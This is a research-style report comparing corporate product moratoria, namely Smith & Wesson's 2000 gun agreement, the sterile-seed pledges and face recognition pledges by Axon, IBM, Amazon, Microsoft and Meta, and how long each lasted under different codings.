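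By then the lawsuits that had led to the agreement were failing. Judges had thrown out suits by Bridgeport, Miami-Dade, Atlanta, New Orleans and Philadelphia, in some cases because state legislatures had barred them. Several other gun makers sued in these cases escaped liability without promising anything. Suits by Chicago, Gary and Detroit were still on appeal in 2002. In 2005 Congress passed the Protection of Lawful Commerce in Arms Act, which gives the gun industry broad protection from such suits. The act removed most of Shultz's original reason for negotiating, though by then the agreement had been defunct for about four years.

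### Whether the promise asked for much

In April 2000, less than four weeks after the signing, Smith & Wesson posted a "clarification" of the agreement on its website. Gun-control advocates thought it made the deal meaningless. The company now said that the rules for dealers covered only its own guns, and that the rule on gun shows did not apply to private sales. Federal law already required licensed dealers to run background checks, so on this reading the gun-show rule changed nothing. Dealers could also meet the requirement that minors be accompanied by an adult just by putting up a sign.

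The Violence Policy Center's *Smith & Wesson “Clarification” of Agreement Between Government and Gunmaker* (2000) argued that most of the remaining terms described what the company already did. Smith & Wesson already supplied trigger locks with all its handguns, and the guns already met the new size and quality standards. The company was also developing a smart gun, and continued that work after the agreement lapsed, largely with federal grants. Hausman, whose readers mostly opposed the deal, likewise noted that Massachusetts law already required many of the same features.

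The Treasury Department's general counsel replied that the wording was clear and that the government would go to court if necessary (Weisman (2000), *Is gun maker's deal with U.S. off target?*). The government had the better argument on gun shows. The White House's *Clinton Administration Reaches Historic Agreement with Smith and Wesson* (2000) announced on the day of the signing that authorized dealers could not sell at a show unless every seller there ran background checks. The agreement itself barred sales at shows unless "all sales by any seller" followed a check, and it did not mention brand. Where the drafters wanted to limit a duty to the company's own products, as with inventory tracking, they wrote the limit in. By contrast, the Boston settlement (text reproduced by Law Insider) expressly limited dealers' duties to Smith & Wesson guns, and it required only "best efforts" on smart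 guns.

If Smith & Wesson's reading of the agreement was right, it had promised very little beyond what it was already doing. Yet buyers kept punishing the company for another year, and most of the recorded fall in sales came after the clarification. Buyers seem to have been reacting to the signing itself, or to the government's account of the agreement.

### Whether it belongs in the sample, and for how long

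The agreement only partly fits the definition of a product moratorium. Smith & Wesson publicly promised not to sell certain guns, and not to sell any guns through certain dealers. But it made those promises to settle lawsuits, under threat of another, and in exchange for benefits. The agreement's terms also let the governments enforce the promises in court, which is not true of most corporate pledges, but nobody did so.

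HUD also stopped enforcing the agreement before the deadlines for its hardest design terms, which were March 2002 for built-in locks and March 2003 for smart guns. So the case shows what happened to a company that promised to hold back guns, but not whether it would have held back a finished gun that customers wanted. Because the promise was coerced and its collapse is unusually famous, a forecaster should run any estimate both with and without this case.

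The promise began on March 17, 2000 under any coding. Under strict coding, which counts a narrowing as an end, it was over by April 12, after 26 days. Under loose coding, it lasted about sixteen and a half months, until August 1, 2001, when the government's failure to enforce it became public, though the company did not announce a withdrawal that day. A coder who relied only on the company's own words would date the end to its annual report in the summer of 2002, more than two years after the signing.

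Buyers and dealers did more than rival products to end this restraint. A major wholesaler dropped Smith & Wesson within about two weeks, and the narrower reading of the agreement appeared within four, long before a competitor could have designed a gun to exploit the new limits. Customers and investors might put similar pressure on an AI developer that paused. But the boycott worked so quickly partly because rivals had refused to sign, which left dealers with plenty of other guns to sell. Smith & Wesson's reason for keeping the promise was also temporary. It had signed to escape lawsuits, and once a new administration dropped the federal threat, the company had little to gain by honoring terms that bound none of its rivals.

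## The pledges not to sell sterile seeds, 1999 to the present

In June 1999, the British company AstraZeneca promised not to sell crops engineered to produce sterile seeds, and the American seed company Monsanto made a similar promise that October. No company has sold such seeds since, so this restraint has lasted about 25 years longer than Smith & Wesson's. How much the promises contributed is unclear, because no company has ever had a finished product to sell.

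### How the seeds would become sterile

In March 1998 the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) and Delta and Pine Land, a Mississippi company that bred cotton and soybeans, received a patent on a way to make a crop's seeds sterile. Opponents soon named it "Terminator". The method adds three genes to a plant. One of them can stop a seed from making a protein that it needs to germinate, but at first a stretch of DNA blocks this gene. USDA explained the process in a public statement revised in 2001, and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) covered it in a study issued as the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Potential impacts of genetic use restriction technologies (GURTs) on agricultural biodiversity* (2002). The steps are roughly these:

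1. The seed company breeds as many generations as it needs, because the seeds stay fertile while the block is in place.
2. Just before selling the seeds, the company treats them with a chemical. This starts a chain reaction that ends with an enzyme cutting out the block.
3. The farmer plants the seeds, and the crop grows normally.
4. When the new seeds in the field are almost mature, the unblocked gene switches on and stops them from making the protein.
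5. The farmer can eat or sell the harvest, but any seeds kept for planting will not grow.

Zeneca, which became part of AstraZeneca in 1999, had the opposite design, in which seeds would be sterile by default. The breeder would apply a chemical in every generation to keep them fertile, and stop the treatment before selling them.

Trait switching is a milder alternative that turns off only the trait engineers added, such as resistance to an insect. A farmer could replant the crop's seeds and get healthy plants, but would have to buy a chemical to restore the trait. Officials call both kinds genetic use restriction technologies, or GURTs, and the shared name later caused a lot of confusion.

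Seed companies wanted sterile seeds because farmers can save part of a harvest and plant it the next year. A company that spends years developing a better wheat may therefore sell it to each farmer only once. Corn growers rarely save seed, because most corn is a hybrid of two parent lines and its offspring grow unevenly and yield less. Cotton, soybeans and wheat mostly pollinate themselves and keep their qualities better, so USDA expected to use the technology in those crops first. Patents can also stop farmers from replanting, but unlike sterility, they expire and have to be enforced country by country. ETC Group (1998), the campaign organization (then called RAFI) that drew public attention to the sterile-seed patent, reported that a USDA spokesman named "Second and Third World" markets as the main targets.

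USDA also presented sterility as a safety feature, since engineered genes could not spread through seeds that never germinate. Lim (2006), in *Grim Sower*, replied that some seeds might stay fertile because the chemical missed them or the added genes separated during reproduction. An FAO ethics panel called the seeds "generally unethical" but said they might be justified where engineered crops could damage wild plants.

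### What Monsanto promised

Monsanto became the campaigners' main target in May 1998, when it bid for Delta and Pine Land. More than 10,000 people in 71 countries sent protest letters to USDA and the FAO, according to Pesticide Action Network's *Monsanto Won't Commercialize Terminator*. In April 1999 Monsanto promised not to sell any sterile-seed technology until an independent review was complete and the company had responded to it. In June Gordon Conway, president of the Rockefeller Foundation, raised his concerns about poor farmers with Monsanto's board.

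Shapiro (1999), in *Open Letter From Monsanto CEO Robert B. Shapiro*, answered Conway on October 4 with a stronger promise, "a public commitment not to commercialize sterile seed technologies". The promise had no expiry date, no exception for particular crops and no condition about competitors. It ruled out sales but not research or patents.

Shapiro acknowledged that Monsanto was giving up little. He called the usefulness of sterile seeds "speculative", both technically and commercially. The Delta and Pine Land method was at least five years from sale and might never work outside the laboratory. He also wrote that Monsanto did not yet own any sterile-seed technology, but ETC Group's *Terminator Terminated?* (1999) attributed a separate patent in the field to the company.

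In the letter, Monsanto gave up the unpopular sterile seeds without conditions but made a weaker promise about trait switching, a possible substitute that would leave seeds fertile. Monsanto held patents on trait-switching methods. It was not spending money on them, but Shapiro did "not rule out their future development and use". For these methods he renewed only the April pledge to wait for a full public discussion.

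Graham (2001), in *Learning from the "Terminator" debacle*, attributes the decision mainly to Conway's rebuke. Monsanto's share price was also suffering, and the controversy threatened to scare off potential buyers of the company. According to the seed seller Fedco Seeds, Monsanto withdrew its $1.8 billion bid for Delta and Pine Land in December 1999, so it no longer expected to own the patent. Delta and Pine Land promised nothing. Its executive Harry Collins said in January 2000, "We never really slowed down" (quoted by ETC Group).

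### AstraZeneca's smaller sacrifice

By its own account, AstraZeneca gave up even less. In February 1999 Zeneca's research director wrote that the company was not developing "any system that would stop farmers growing second-generation seed" and did not intend to, according to GMWatch's *Syngenta breaks promise on development of "Terminator" genetically modified plants* (2001). Singh reported for the Third World Network that the director also said the project had stopped in 1992. If so, the company was promising not to resume work it had abandoned seven years earlier. Campaigners doubted the date, because an AstraZeneca joint venture had won a seed-sterility patent in 1997 on a claim made in 1995. In June 1999 the company told the UN's biodiversity convention that it would not commercialize the technology.

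AstraZeneca's agricultural chemicals business then became part of Syngenta, which applied in 2001 to run an English field trial of plants with a chemical gene switch. Local campaigners called this a broken promise. But if the switch controlled only a trait, the trial did not breach the February letter, which was about technology that would stop farmers from growing a second generation. Lim notes that Syngenta won another sterile-seed patent in 2004 while still saying it would not sell the seeds. The patent did not break that pledge, but the company evidently wanted to keep the option of selling them.

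### Three added words

Monsanto's 2005 Pledge Report described the 1999 promise as one "not to commercialize sterile-seed technologies in food crops". The limit to food crops was new and would have allowed sterile cotton, tobacco and grass, as Greenpeace warned in *Biotech giant Monsanto revises pledge on suicide seeds*. Cotton mattered most, because it was Delta and Pine Land's main business and the likely first use of the technology.

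Campaigners publicized the change on February 20, 2006, in ETC Group's *Monsanto May Commercialize Terminator* (2006). The promise changed almost daily in the correspondence that followed, which ETC Group (2006) published in full. The last row of the table comes from a Monsanto web page quoted in Genetic Literacy Project's *What's the controversy over 'terminator' seeds?*.

| Date | Monsanto's statement | Crops covered |
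|---|---|---|
| October 4, 1999 | Shapiro's letter | All |
| 2005 | Pledge Report | Food crops |
| February 22, 2006 | UK press statement | Food crops |
| February 24, 2006 | Email from the UK office | All |
| February 27, 2006 | Apology from US headquarters | All |
| After 2007 | Web page | Food crops |

In its press statement, the UK office repeated the new wording but insisted that the policy had not changed. It also quoted Shapiro's sentence about not ruling out future development as proof that Monsanto had always kept its options open, but Shapiro had written that about trait switching, not sterile seeds. Two days later, the same office wrote that the promise covered "all of our agricultural crops". Lucy Sharratt of the Ban Terminator Campaign replied that the two statements were not identical and asked which was correct.

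On February 27, Diane Herndon, Monsanto's director of public policy, apologized for the confusion and restated the company's commitment "to not use genetic engineering methods that result in sterile seeds. Period."

ETC Group thought that Monsanto had changed the wording on purpose. Roger Krueger, who represented the seed industry at UN talks, had described Monsanto's position the same way in January, according to the campaigner who spoke to him. Krueger had also co-written a 2003 industry paper in favor of the technology, and ETC Group had criticized the choice of author at the time. Herndon said the writers had wanted to distinguish sterile seeds from trait switching. That explains why the report discusses the subject, but adding "in food crops" doesn't help distinguish the two.

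Careless drafting is still plausible. Monsanto had no sterile seeds to sell in any crop, and it dropped the wording within a week, whereas a company with real plans for sterile cotton might have defended it. The UK office seems to have misread Shapiro's letter, which looks more like confusion than strategy. But the wording returned to Monsanto's website after the company had apologized for it, perhaps because somebody copied an old text. The evidence suggests that Monsanto was comfortable with a narrower promise than Shapiro's but had no definite plan to sell the sterile seeds that promise would have allowed.

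### The UN recommendation and the national bans

The dispute came a month before governments were due to reconsider their own position on the seeds. In May 2000, the members of the Convention on Biological Diversity, a UN treaty, had recommended that countries not approve field tests of GURTs until scientific data could justify them, or commercial use until the ecological, social and economic effects had been strictly assessed. The convention's *Genetic Use Restriction Technologies (GURTs)* contains the full text.

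This recommendation was broader than Monsanto's promise because it also covered trait switching. It was weaker than a ban because it was advisory and allowed approval once the conditions were met. ETC Group (2000) complained that governments had failed to act, although campaigners later defended the same text as a "de facto moratorium". The United States, home to Monsanto and Delta and Pine Land, has never ratified the treaty, so the recommendation did not apply to its government.

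Governments reaffirmed the recommendation in 2002, as the Convention on Biological Diversity records. In February 2005 Canada led an unsuccessful attempt to let countries approve field tests and sales. When delegates met in Curitiba, Brazil in March 2006, New Zealand, Australia and Switzerland supported new wording that would allow case-by-case risk assessment. Malaysia opposed it on behalf of a large group of developing countries, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 23 March 2006* (2006). Delegates removed the wording and reaffirmed the original text, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 20–31 March 2006* (2006).

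Brazil and India went further and banned the technology. Brazil's ban has faced at least two challenges, according to CBAN's *Terminator Technology*, a page from a Canadian campaign network. In December 2013 a congressional commission removed from its agenda a bill that would have allowed the seeds, after 35,000 people and organizations signed a petition. Farming interests in Congress introduced another bill in 2015, so some people there evidently still expected to profit from the technology.

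### Two takeovers

Monsanto finally bought Delta and Pine Land in 2007, for $1.5 billion. When the takeover was announced, ETC Group noted that Delta and Pine Land had repeatedly vowed to sell sterile seeds and claimed to be growing cotton and tobacco with the sterility genes in greenhouses. The purchase put the company that most openly wanted to sell the seeds under the control of one that had promised not to. The US government required the two companies to give up a cottonseed business and other assets to protect competition, but the Department of Justice's announcement, *Justice Department Requires Divestitures in $1.5 Billion Merger* (2007), did not mention sterile seeds.

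Bayer, the German chemical and drug company, took over Monsanto in 2018. The American competition settlement again dealt with the sale of seed and chemical businesses, according to the Federal Register's *United States of America v. Bayer AG and Monsanto Company* (2018). Singh had reported the campaigners' argument that takeovers make such promises meaningless, because a new owner may not feel bound by them. Two changes of ownership have not led to sterile seeds being sold. The original patents have also expired, according to the Genetic Literacy Project, so other companies no longer need a license to use the method. CBAN says the seeds have still never been field-tested or sold.

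### Why nobody sold the seeds

Delta and Pine Land's failure to sell sterile seeds is the best evidence of how much Monsanto's promise mattered. Delta and Pine Land held rights to the technology from 1998 to 2007, had made no such promise and hoped to have seeds ready to sell shortly after 2000, but it never got them past the greenhouse. Monsanto's promise therefore probably kept few sterile seeds off the market in those years. The promise may still have slowed the work, since Monsanto had far more money and could have supplied valuable traits to combine with sterility.

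Part of the obstacle was technical. In 2001 the FAO study found that several parts of the Delta and Pine Land method worked, but nobody had yet made the whole method work. It estimated that prototypes were five to ten years away. Sterile seeds would also be worth selling only in varieties much better than those farmers could save for free. USDA itself doubted the expense would be justified for many varieties.

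To stop replanting, seed companies could also use patents, hybrids, and contracts in which farmers agreed not to save seed. The industry had sold no sterile seeds by 2022, but according to Bayer (2023), genetically modified seed made up 53% of the world seed market that year, with sales of about $23.8 billion.

The technology probably had some commercial value, though. CBAN estimates that Canadian farmers plant about 90% of their wheat from saved seed, and that buying this seed instead would cost them $95 million a year. That sum, for one crop in one country, is a little over 1% of Monsanto's 2006 revenue of $7.3 billion. The largest gains would have come in developing countries with weak patent protection. But according to the FAO study, the poorest farmers there were unlikely to buy such seeds, and many of those countries' governments led the opposition.

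Campaigners made breaking the pledge riskier for Monsanto. They noticed three words in a corporate report and had an apology a week after publicizing them. They would almost certainly have noticed an actual sale, because engineered crops need regulatory approval and farmers who replanted seeds from their harvest would see nothing come up. Official backing also helped, because Monsanto lost no sales to rivals by keeping its word where a ban applied to every company. The UN recommendation cannot explain why Monsanto made the promise, because it came seven months later.

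Delta and Pine Land faced the same hostile public and the same bans abroad, so its failure doesn't clearly show which of these causes mattered most. But the company never reached a field trial in the United States, even though neither the bans nor the UN recommendation prevented one there. This suggests that technical difficulty and low commercial value were the main reasons sterile seeds stayed off the market, while campaigners and governments kept the seeds unattractive to companies.

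### How far anyone tested the promise

Neither promise counts as a tested pledge, because a test requires a finished product and willing customers. Monsanto came closest in 2007, when it acquired a research program that it could have funded. It later said on its website that it had "no plans or research" that would violate its commitment. That suggests it did not continue the work, but the promise may not have been the reason.

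The recorded duration of Monsanto's promise depends heavily on how it is coded. A coder who counts any narrowing as an end would record about six years, ending with the 2005 report. One who treats the apology as a correction, and accepts only a dated confirmation of the full promise, would record at least 6.4 years. If the absence of any sale is enough, the promise has lasted 27 years and is still in force, which would raise any average that included it. AstraZeneca's promise adds little independent evidence, because it concerned the same technology and came in response to the same campaign.

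## Face recognition moratoria, 2019 to 2026

In June 2020, Amazon promised to stop offering its face recognition software to police. Unlike Monsanto, which never had sterile seeds to sell, Amazon already had a working product on the market. IBM and Microsoft made their own promises the same week. Axon, the leading American maker of police body cameras, had made one a year earlier, and Meta restricted face recognition on Facebook in 2021.

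None of the five companies has openly withdrawn its promise. But Axon has since tested face recognition on police officers' cameras, IBM has signed a contract to build a face-matching system for the British government, and Meta has shipped face recognition code in the app for its smart glasses. Whether these actions broke a promise depends mostly on the exact wording of each announcement.

### What the software does

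Face recognition software turns a picture of a face into a set of numbers, often called a faceprint, and measures how similar it is to other faceprints. One-to-one matching checks whether two pictures show the same person, as when a phone unlocks for its owner. One-to-many matching searches a database for the most similar faces, and police use it to identify suspects.

Some related software analyzes faces without identifying whose they are. Government Technology's *Axon Decides Against Facial Recognition for Body Cameras* explains that face detection determines whether an image contains a face, and re-identification finds each appearance of the same face in a video. A company can therefore give up face matching and still sell these other tools.

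Critics worried about both errors and surveillance. By May 2021, several Americans, all Black men, had been wrongly arrested in cases blamed on the software, according to Biometric Update's *Amazon extends police facial recognition moratorium*. More accurate software would reduce those errors but make it easier to track people in public.

### Axon's pledge and the Edmonton trial

In 2019 Axon, which makes the Taser stun gun, supplied 47 of the 69 largest American police agencies with body cameras and software, according to Biometric Update's *Axon pledges not to add facial biometrics to body cameras*. Axon had set up an outside board in 2018 to advise it on AI. The board could publish its views but not block a product.

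The *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) concluded that face recognition was "not currently reliable enough to ethically justify its use on body-worn cameras". The board opposed any deployment until the technology was far more accurate and worked equally well across races, genders and other groups. Even then, the board would have to consider whether the use was ethical. It asked Axon to commit to not developing face matching products, whether for cameras or for its online evidence store.

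On June 27, 2019, Axon announced that it "will not be commercializing face matching products on our body cameras", and added "at this time". Its ethics board had asked it to stop development, but Axon ruled out only commercial products on body cameras. *Police cam maker nixes facial recognition deployment* (2019) reported that Axon planned to continue its research. Techdirt's *Axon Ethics Board Pulls Plug On Facial Recognition Tech* (2019) pointed out the same day that Axon could return to the idea whenever it liked.

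Face recognition returned in December 2025, in a trial by up to 50 police officers in Edmonton, Canada. Software compared the faces their cameras recorded with a watch list of 6,341 people whom police had flagged as dangerous or likely to escape, and another 724 wanted on serious warrants. Sentinel Colorado reported that officers did not learn of any matches while on patrol, and that trained colleagues reviewed the matches later at the station.

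Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, defended the trial in a blog post, *Exploring the future of responsible facial recognition on body-worn cameras* (Smith, 2025). He described it as early field research and wrote, "This is not a launch." He said that the software had become much more accurate, that rules for its use were clearer, and that police agencies still wanted it, as they had in 2019. Axon therefore probably gave up some business by waiting.

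Barry Friedman, who had chaired the ethics board, objected that Axon was moving ahead without enough public debate or outside testing, and asked it to publish its evaluations. Axon told reporters that distance, lighting and camera angle can still reduce accuracy more for people with darker skin. On that evidence, the software had not met the board's condition that it work equally well for everyone. In 2019 the board had also found problems with matching faces against even a small "most wanted" list, whereas Edmonton's list had about 7,000 names.

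By then the board could not enforce its conditions on Axon. Friedman and seven other members had resigned in 2022 over Axon's plan for a drone armed with a Taser. Axon now consults a different advisory council, and Smith wrote that the council's advice had informed the trial.

The trial ends the restraint that the board asked for, but it does not break Axon's 2019 promise as worded, because Axon did not sell a product and had promised only "at this time". A coder measuring how long Axon kept face matching off officers' cameras would record 6.4 years, ending in December 2025.

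Axon has not announced a face recognition product since. A system failure stopped matching for a week of the Edmonton trial, and police asked to extend the trial into January, according to Biometric Update's *Corsight revealed as facial recognition supplier for Canadian police bodycam trial*. The head of the city's police commission said that police would report on the trial before doing anything further. Alberta's privacy commissioner received the police's privacy assessment only on the day they announced the trial, and was still reviewing it in April 2026, according to Taproot Edmonton's *Headlines* (2026). When Axon (2026) announced its newest camera that October, it advertised 25 times the AI processing power of earlier models and listed several AI features, but did not mention face recognition.

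### Three pledges in one week

On May 25, 2020, a Minneapolis police officer killed George Floyd, a Black man, and protests spread through the United States and abroad. IBM announced its withdrawal from face recognition on June 8, Amazon its moratorium on June 10, and Microsoft its pledge on June 11. The three decisions were not independent, because the companies faced the same protests, and Amazon and Microsoft knew of the earlier announcements.

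The protests added to older pressure. Access Now, a digital rights group, said civil society groups and investors had been pressing Amazon for years (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *Amazon halts police use of Rekognition*). Two weeks before the moratorium, Amazon's shareholders had voted on several proposals about its face recognition and surveillance products. Microsoft had been asking for a federal law since 2018 (The Next Web, *Microsoft's pause on facial recognition sales could speed up federal rules*, 2020).

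In June 2020 a law on police use of face recognition seemed possible, because Democrats in Congress had just introduced a police reform bill that would have blocked real-time face recognition on federal officers' body camera footage, according to BloombergQuint's *Amazon to Pause Use of Facial Recognition Software by Police*. Amazon said it hoped its one-year pause would give Congress enough time. Congress never passed such a law, so the companies had to decide what to do with promises they had made partly to cover the period until it did.

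### IBM and "general purpose" software

IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, announced in a letter to Congress about racial justice that the company had "sunset its general purpose facial recognition and analysis software products" (reproduced in *IBM takes a stand on race and bias*). Krishna added that IBM opposed the use of any technology, including other vendors' face recognition, for mass surveillance, racial profiling or violations of basic rights. Meyer (2020), in *IBM pulls out of facial recognition, fearing racial profiling and mass surveillance*, called the decision the boldest step yet by a large technology company.

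IBM's letter set no end date and named no law that would lead the company to return to the business. But the letter did not define "general purpose". IBM would also continue to support existing clients, according to ASIS International's *IBM Discontinues Facial Recognition Business to Advance Racial Equality*.

In 2023 IBM signed a £54.7 million contract with the UK Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing and immigration. Wilding, in *IBM promised to back off facial recognition*, reported that the company would first build a fingerprint-matching system, then add face matching for immigration officials and later for law enforcement. The system would compare one photo with a whole database. In September 2020 IBM had described this one-to-many matching as the type "most likely to be used for mass surveillance".

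IBM denied any conflict with its promise. A spokesman said the company still did not offer general purpose face recognition, and that the Home Office system would help officials identify suspects from stored photos. He said the system could not take in video, which it would normally need to pick faces out of a crowd. Matt Mahmoudi of Amnesty International replied that no one-to-many system is compatible with human rights law, and a member of Black Lives Matter UK accused IBM of exploiting Floyd's memory to win a contract.

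IBM can reasonably argue that the Home Office contract was consistent with the wording of its 2020 letter. "General purpose" most naturally means software that a customer can buy and put to any use, and the Home Office was paying for a system built for its own needs. Searching stored photos is also not mass surveillance in itself. The pledge apparently never ruled out this kind of contract, but most people who read in 2020 that IBM was leaving the business would not have expected it to build face matching for law enforcement three years later.

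### Amazon and the FBI

On June 10, 2020, Amazon announced "a one-year moratorium on police use of Amazon's facial-recognition technology" in a two-paragraph blog post. The company exempted groups that use the software, called Rekognition, to find missing children and victims of human trafficking.

Unlike IBM's promise, Amazon's covered a product that the company kept selling to customers other than the police. Rekognition was ready, and Amazon had been seeking police customers, so the pledge counts as tested from the first day. The financial test was probably mild, because police must have accounted for only a very small part of Amazon's sales.

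Amazon soon narrowed the moratorium's wording. Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* compared archived copies of Amazon's service terms. The June 24 copy did not mention the moratorium. By June 26, the terms included it but limited it to police use of face comparison in criminal investigations. The blog post had not limited the moratorium to that feature or that purpose.

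This change narrowed the promise 16 days after Amazon announced it. It may not have weakened the promise much, since police mostly want face comparison for criminal investigations. Amazon may also have been turning a hurried announcement into terms its lawyers could apply. Still, the change gave Amazon a way to answer later complaints.

In May 2021, with no federal law expected soon, Amazon extended its one-year moratorium indefinitely and declined to explain why. It could have resumed sales when the year ended without breaking its pledge, so the extension is the best evidence in any of the five cases that a company continued a moratorium voluntarily.

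The first serious challenge to Amazon's moratorium came in January 2024, when a Justice Department list of AI projects showed that the FBI was starting to use Rekognition. The FBI planned to adapt the software to find items containing "nudity, weapons, explosives, and other identifying information" in images and video. Amazon said the suggestion that it had relaxed the moratorium was "false". It said that Rekognition has many features that do not compare faces and that nothing in the list showed a violation.

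Amazon is right that the list does not prove a breach, because a customer can search for guns in a video without using face comparison. But Computer Weekly had also asked whether the moratorium covered federal agencies such as the FBI, and whether Amazon had blocked the FBI's access to the face features. Amazon answered neither question in its reply, and the FBI declined to comment.

In another dispute, Charles Forrest, a former employee who was suing Amazon over his dismissal, claimed that British police had run the company's face recognition on millions of mugshots. Biometric Update had not verified his documents, and its article *AWS says it's keeping its word on cops' use of Rekognition* noted that some passages in them seemed to treat any use of Amazon's cloud services as use of Rekognition. Amazon's first response, in June 2024, emphasized that its moratorium was not a legal obligation.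 The company then denied outright that it had breached the moratorium. It did not argue that British police fell outside the promise, which suggests that it saw the moratorium as applying beyond the United States.

### Microsoft's wait for a national law

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said on June 11, 2020 that the company would not sell face recognition to US police departments "until we have a national law in place grounded in human rights". He also said Microsoft had no such customers at the time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Microsoft says it won't sell facial recognition software to police* (2020). Microsoft therefore lost no existing sales by making the promise.

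Microsoft did give up possible sales. Reuters reported in April 2019 that the company had turned down a California police agency that wanted face recognition in its officers' cars and body cameras. The product was ready and at least one customer had asked for it, so this pledge also counts as tested, though Microsoft was already refusing some police sales before it promised to refuse them all.

Microsoft can lobby for the law that would end its moratorium, but only Congress can pass it. The company did keep some discretion, because it presumably meant to decide for itself whether a new law was "grounded in human rights". Congress has passed no law for it to judge, so a promise that sounded temporary has lasted as long as an indefinite one would have.

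Microsoft later wrote the promise into its service terms. According to Wilding, its website said by 2023 that Microsoft policy prohibited use of its Azure AI Face service "by or for state or local police in the US". The words "or for" also bar contractors from running searches on a police department's behalf. The policy leaves out federal agencies such as the FBI, but Brad Smith had spoken of "police departments", a phrase that Americans don't normally use for the FBI, so this looks more like a clarification than a narrowing.

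By June 2024 Microsoft had also extended the restriction to generative AI, barring American police from using its Azure OpenAI service, which gives customers access to OpenAI's models, for face recognition. Generative AI of that kind was not on sale in 2020, so a company that wanted to avoid keeping its promise could have treated it as a separate product.

### Meta, from photo tags to smart glasses

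Meta's promise concerned Facebook's own use of face recognition rather than sales to police. For years the site had recognized people in users' photos and suggested their names. On November 2, 2021, Meta, Facebook's newly renamed parent company, announced that it would shut the system down and delete the faceprints of more than a billion people, according to PBS's *Facebook to shut down face-recognition system, delete data* (2021).

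Jerome Pesenti, Meta's vice president for AI, cited "growing societal concerns" and the lack of clear rules from regulators. Meta also had legal reasons to retreat. It has paid a $5 billion federal fine over privacy violations and agreed to settlements of more than $2 billion over face data in Illinois and Texas, according to Tech Brew's *Meta does an about-face*.

Meta promised to end photo tagging on Facebook and did so, but this was the only part of the announcement that outsiders could check. Beyond that, it said it would limit face recognition to "a narrow set of use cases" (DW's *Facebook to end its facial recognition system* (2021)) and move "toward narrower forms of personal authentication" (Bryant, in *Facebook to close its facial recognition system*). The company also kept DeepFace, the model behind the tagging system. *Facebook, But Not Meta, Ends Face Recognition* (2021) quotes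 the researcher Kate Crawford criticizing that decision.

Meta began using face matching again in October 2024, in two tests that did not bring back photo tagging. One was meant to catch scam advertisements that used celebrities' photos, and the other to let people back into locked accounts. Account recovery is a form of personal authentication, and checking advertisements against a limited group of celebrities' faces is arguably a narrow use.

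Meta's plans for smart glasses are harder to reconcile with the 2021 statement. In February 2026 *The New York Times* reported that Meta was working on a feature called Name Tag that would let wearers of its Ray-Ban glasses identify people nearby. It also described a proposal in an internal memo to launch the feature when civil society groups likely to object would be busy with other concerns. Meta said it would take a "thoughtful approach" and had not announced a launch.

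In June, *WIRED* found Name Tag code inside the Meta AI app, which is installed on about 50 million phones. According to *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Constantin, 2026), the code could turn faces seen through the glasses into biometric signatures and store unrecognized faces on the phone. It had been in the app since January, while Meta was saying publicly that it had made no final decision about face recognition. Meta removed the code a day after the article appeared and denied that the two were related, which is hard to believe given the timing.

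In July, Meta's chief technology officer, Andrew Bosworth, confirmed that the company was still exploring face identification for the glasses (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta CTO confirms facial recognition in AI glasses*). Bosworth said that blind users ask for this more than anything else, because they want to know who is in the room. People with brain injuries that affect their memory had made similar requests. He said the aim was to recognize people the user already knows, not to build a central database of faces.

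That is a serious argument, and helping a blind person recognize friends is a narrow use by most standards. But the same glasses could also identify people who never agreed to be identified, and Tech Brew raised the possibility that police could eventually get access to the data. Meta could plausibly say it had kept to its 2021 statement if it sold the feature only to people with disabilities, but offering it to everyone who buys the glasses would be a return to the "broad identification" that Pesenti said the company was leaving.

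### Five wordings and how long each lasted

The table gives two lengths for each promise. The first runs to the earliest event that a critic could call the promise's end, and the second runs to December 2026, assuming the promise still stands.

| Company | Start | Earliest arguable end | Length to that point | Length if it still stands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axon | June 27, 2019 | Edmonton trial, December 2025 | 6.4 years | 7.4 years |
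| IBM | June 8, 2020 | Home Office contract, 2023 | About 3 years | 6.5 years |
| Amazon | June 10, 2020 | Narrower terms, June 26, 2020 | 16 days | 6.5 years |
| Microsoft | June 11, 2020 | None | Not applicable | 6.5 years |
| Meta | November 2, 2021 | Code in the app, January 2026 | 4.2 years | 5.1 years |

The last column may overstate durations for companies that have gone quiet, because it includes time after their last confirmation. IBM and Microsoft last confirmed their positions to reporters in 2023, and Amazon did so in June 2024. Counting only up to those dates gives minimum durations of about three years for IBM and Microsoft and four for Amazon. A coder who ignores Amazon's early change of terms but counts the FBI's use as a breach would get a middle value of 3.6 years for Amazon.

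Axon's "at this time" was the easiest condition to escape, since the company could decide on any day that circumstances had changed. IBM's "general purpose" left an exception that the company could use immediately. Microsoft's "until we have a national law" was the most restrictive of the three phrases, because only Congress could satisfy it. Amazon's one-year limit would have let it resume sales in June 2021, but it also forced the company to make a public decision that the others never had to make.

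How bold a pledge sounded in 2020 was a poor guide to what it prevented. IBM appeared to be leaving the business for good, but it was the first of the five to sign a large contract that critics called a reversal. Amazon promised only a one-year pause, and nobody has shown that police have since used its face comparison in a criminal investigation.

Axon and Meta both seem to have moved back toward face recognition when the product became more attractive and the political risk of selling it fell. Axon's chief executive gave better technology and demand from police as reasons. In Meta's case, Tech Brew pointed to the success of the glasses and to a Trump administration that seemed less likely to enforce privacy rules aggressively. Competition does not explain Axon's return very well, because Axon moved before Motorola Solutions, its closest competitor in body cameras. Motorola told reporters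 in December 2025 that it could add face recognition too but had "intentionally abstained" from using it to identify people proactively, though it did not rule out doing so later.

How much a company depends on the restricted customer may also matter. Amazon and Microsoft kept their restrictions on police departments, a minor market for them, while Axon loosened a restriction on its main market. This is what we would expect if companies tend to keep restrictions that lose them little revenue, though three cases are weak evidence.

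### Who supplied the police instead

When Brad Smith announced Microsoft's pledge, he said such steps would achieve less if other companies did not follow, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft won't sell facial recognition tech to police, echoing Amazon, and IBM*. Many did not follow, and police could already buy face recognition from specialist companies that had few other customers and much less reason to worry about a boycott.

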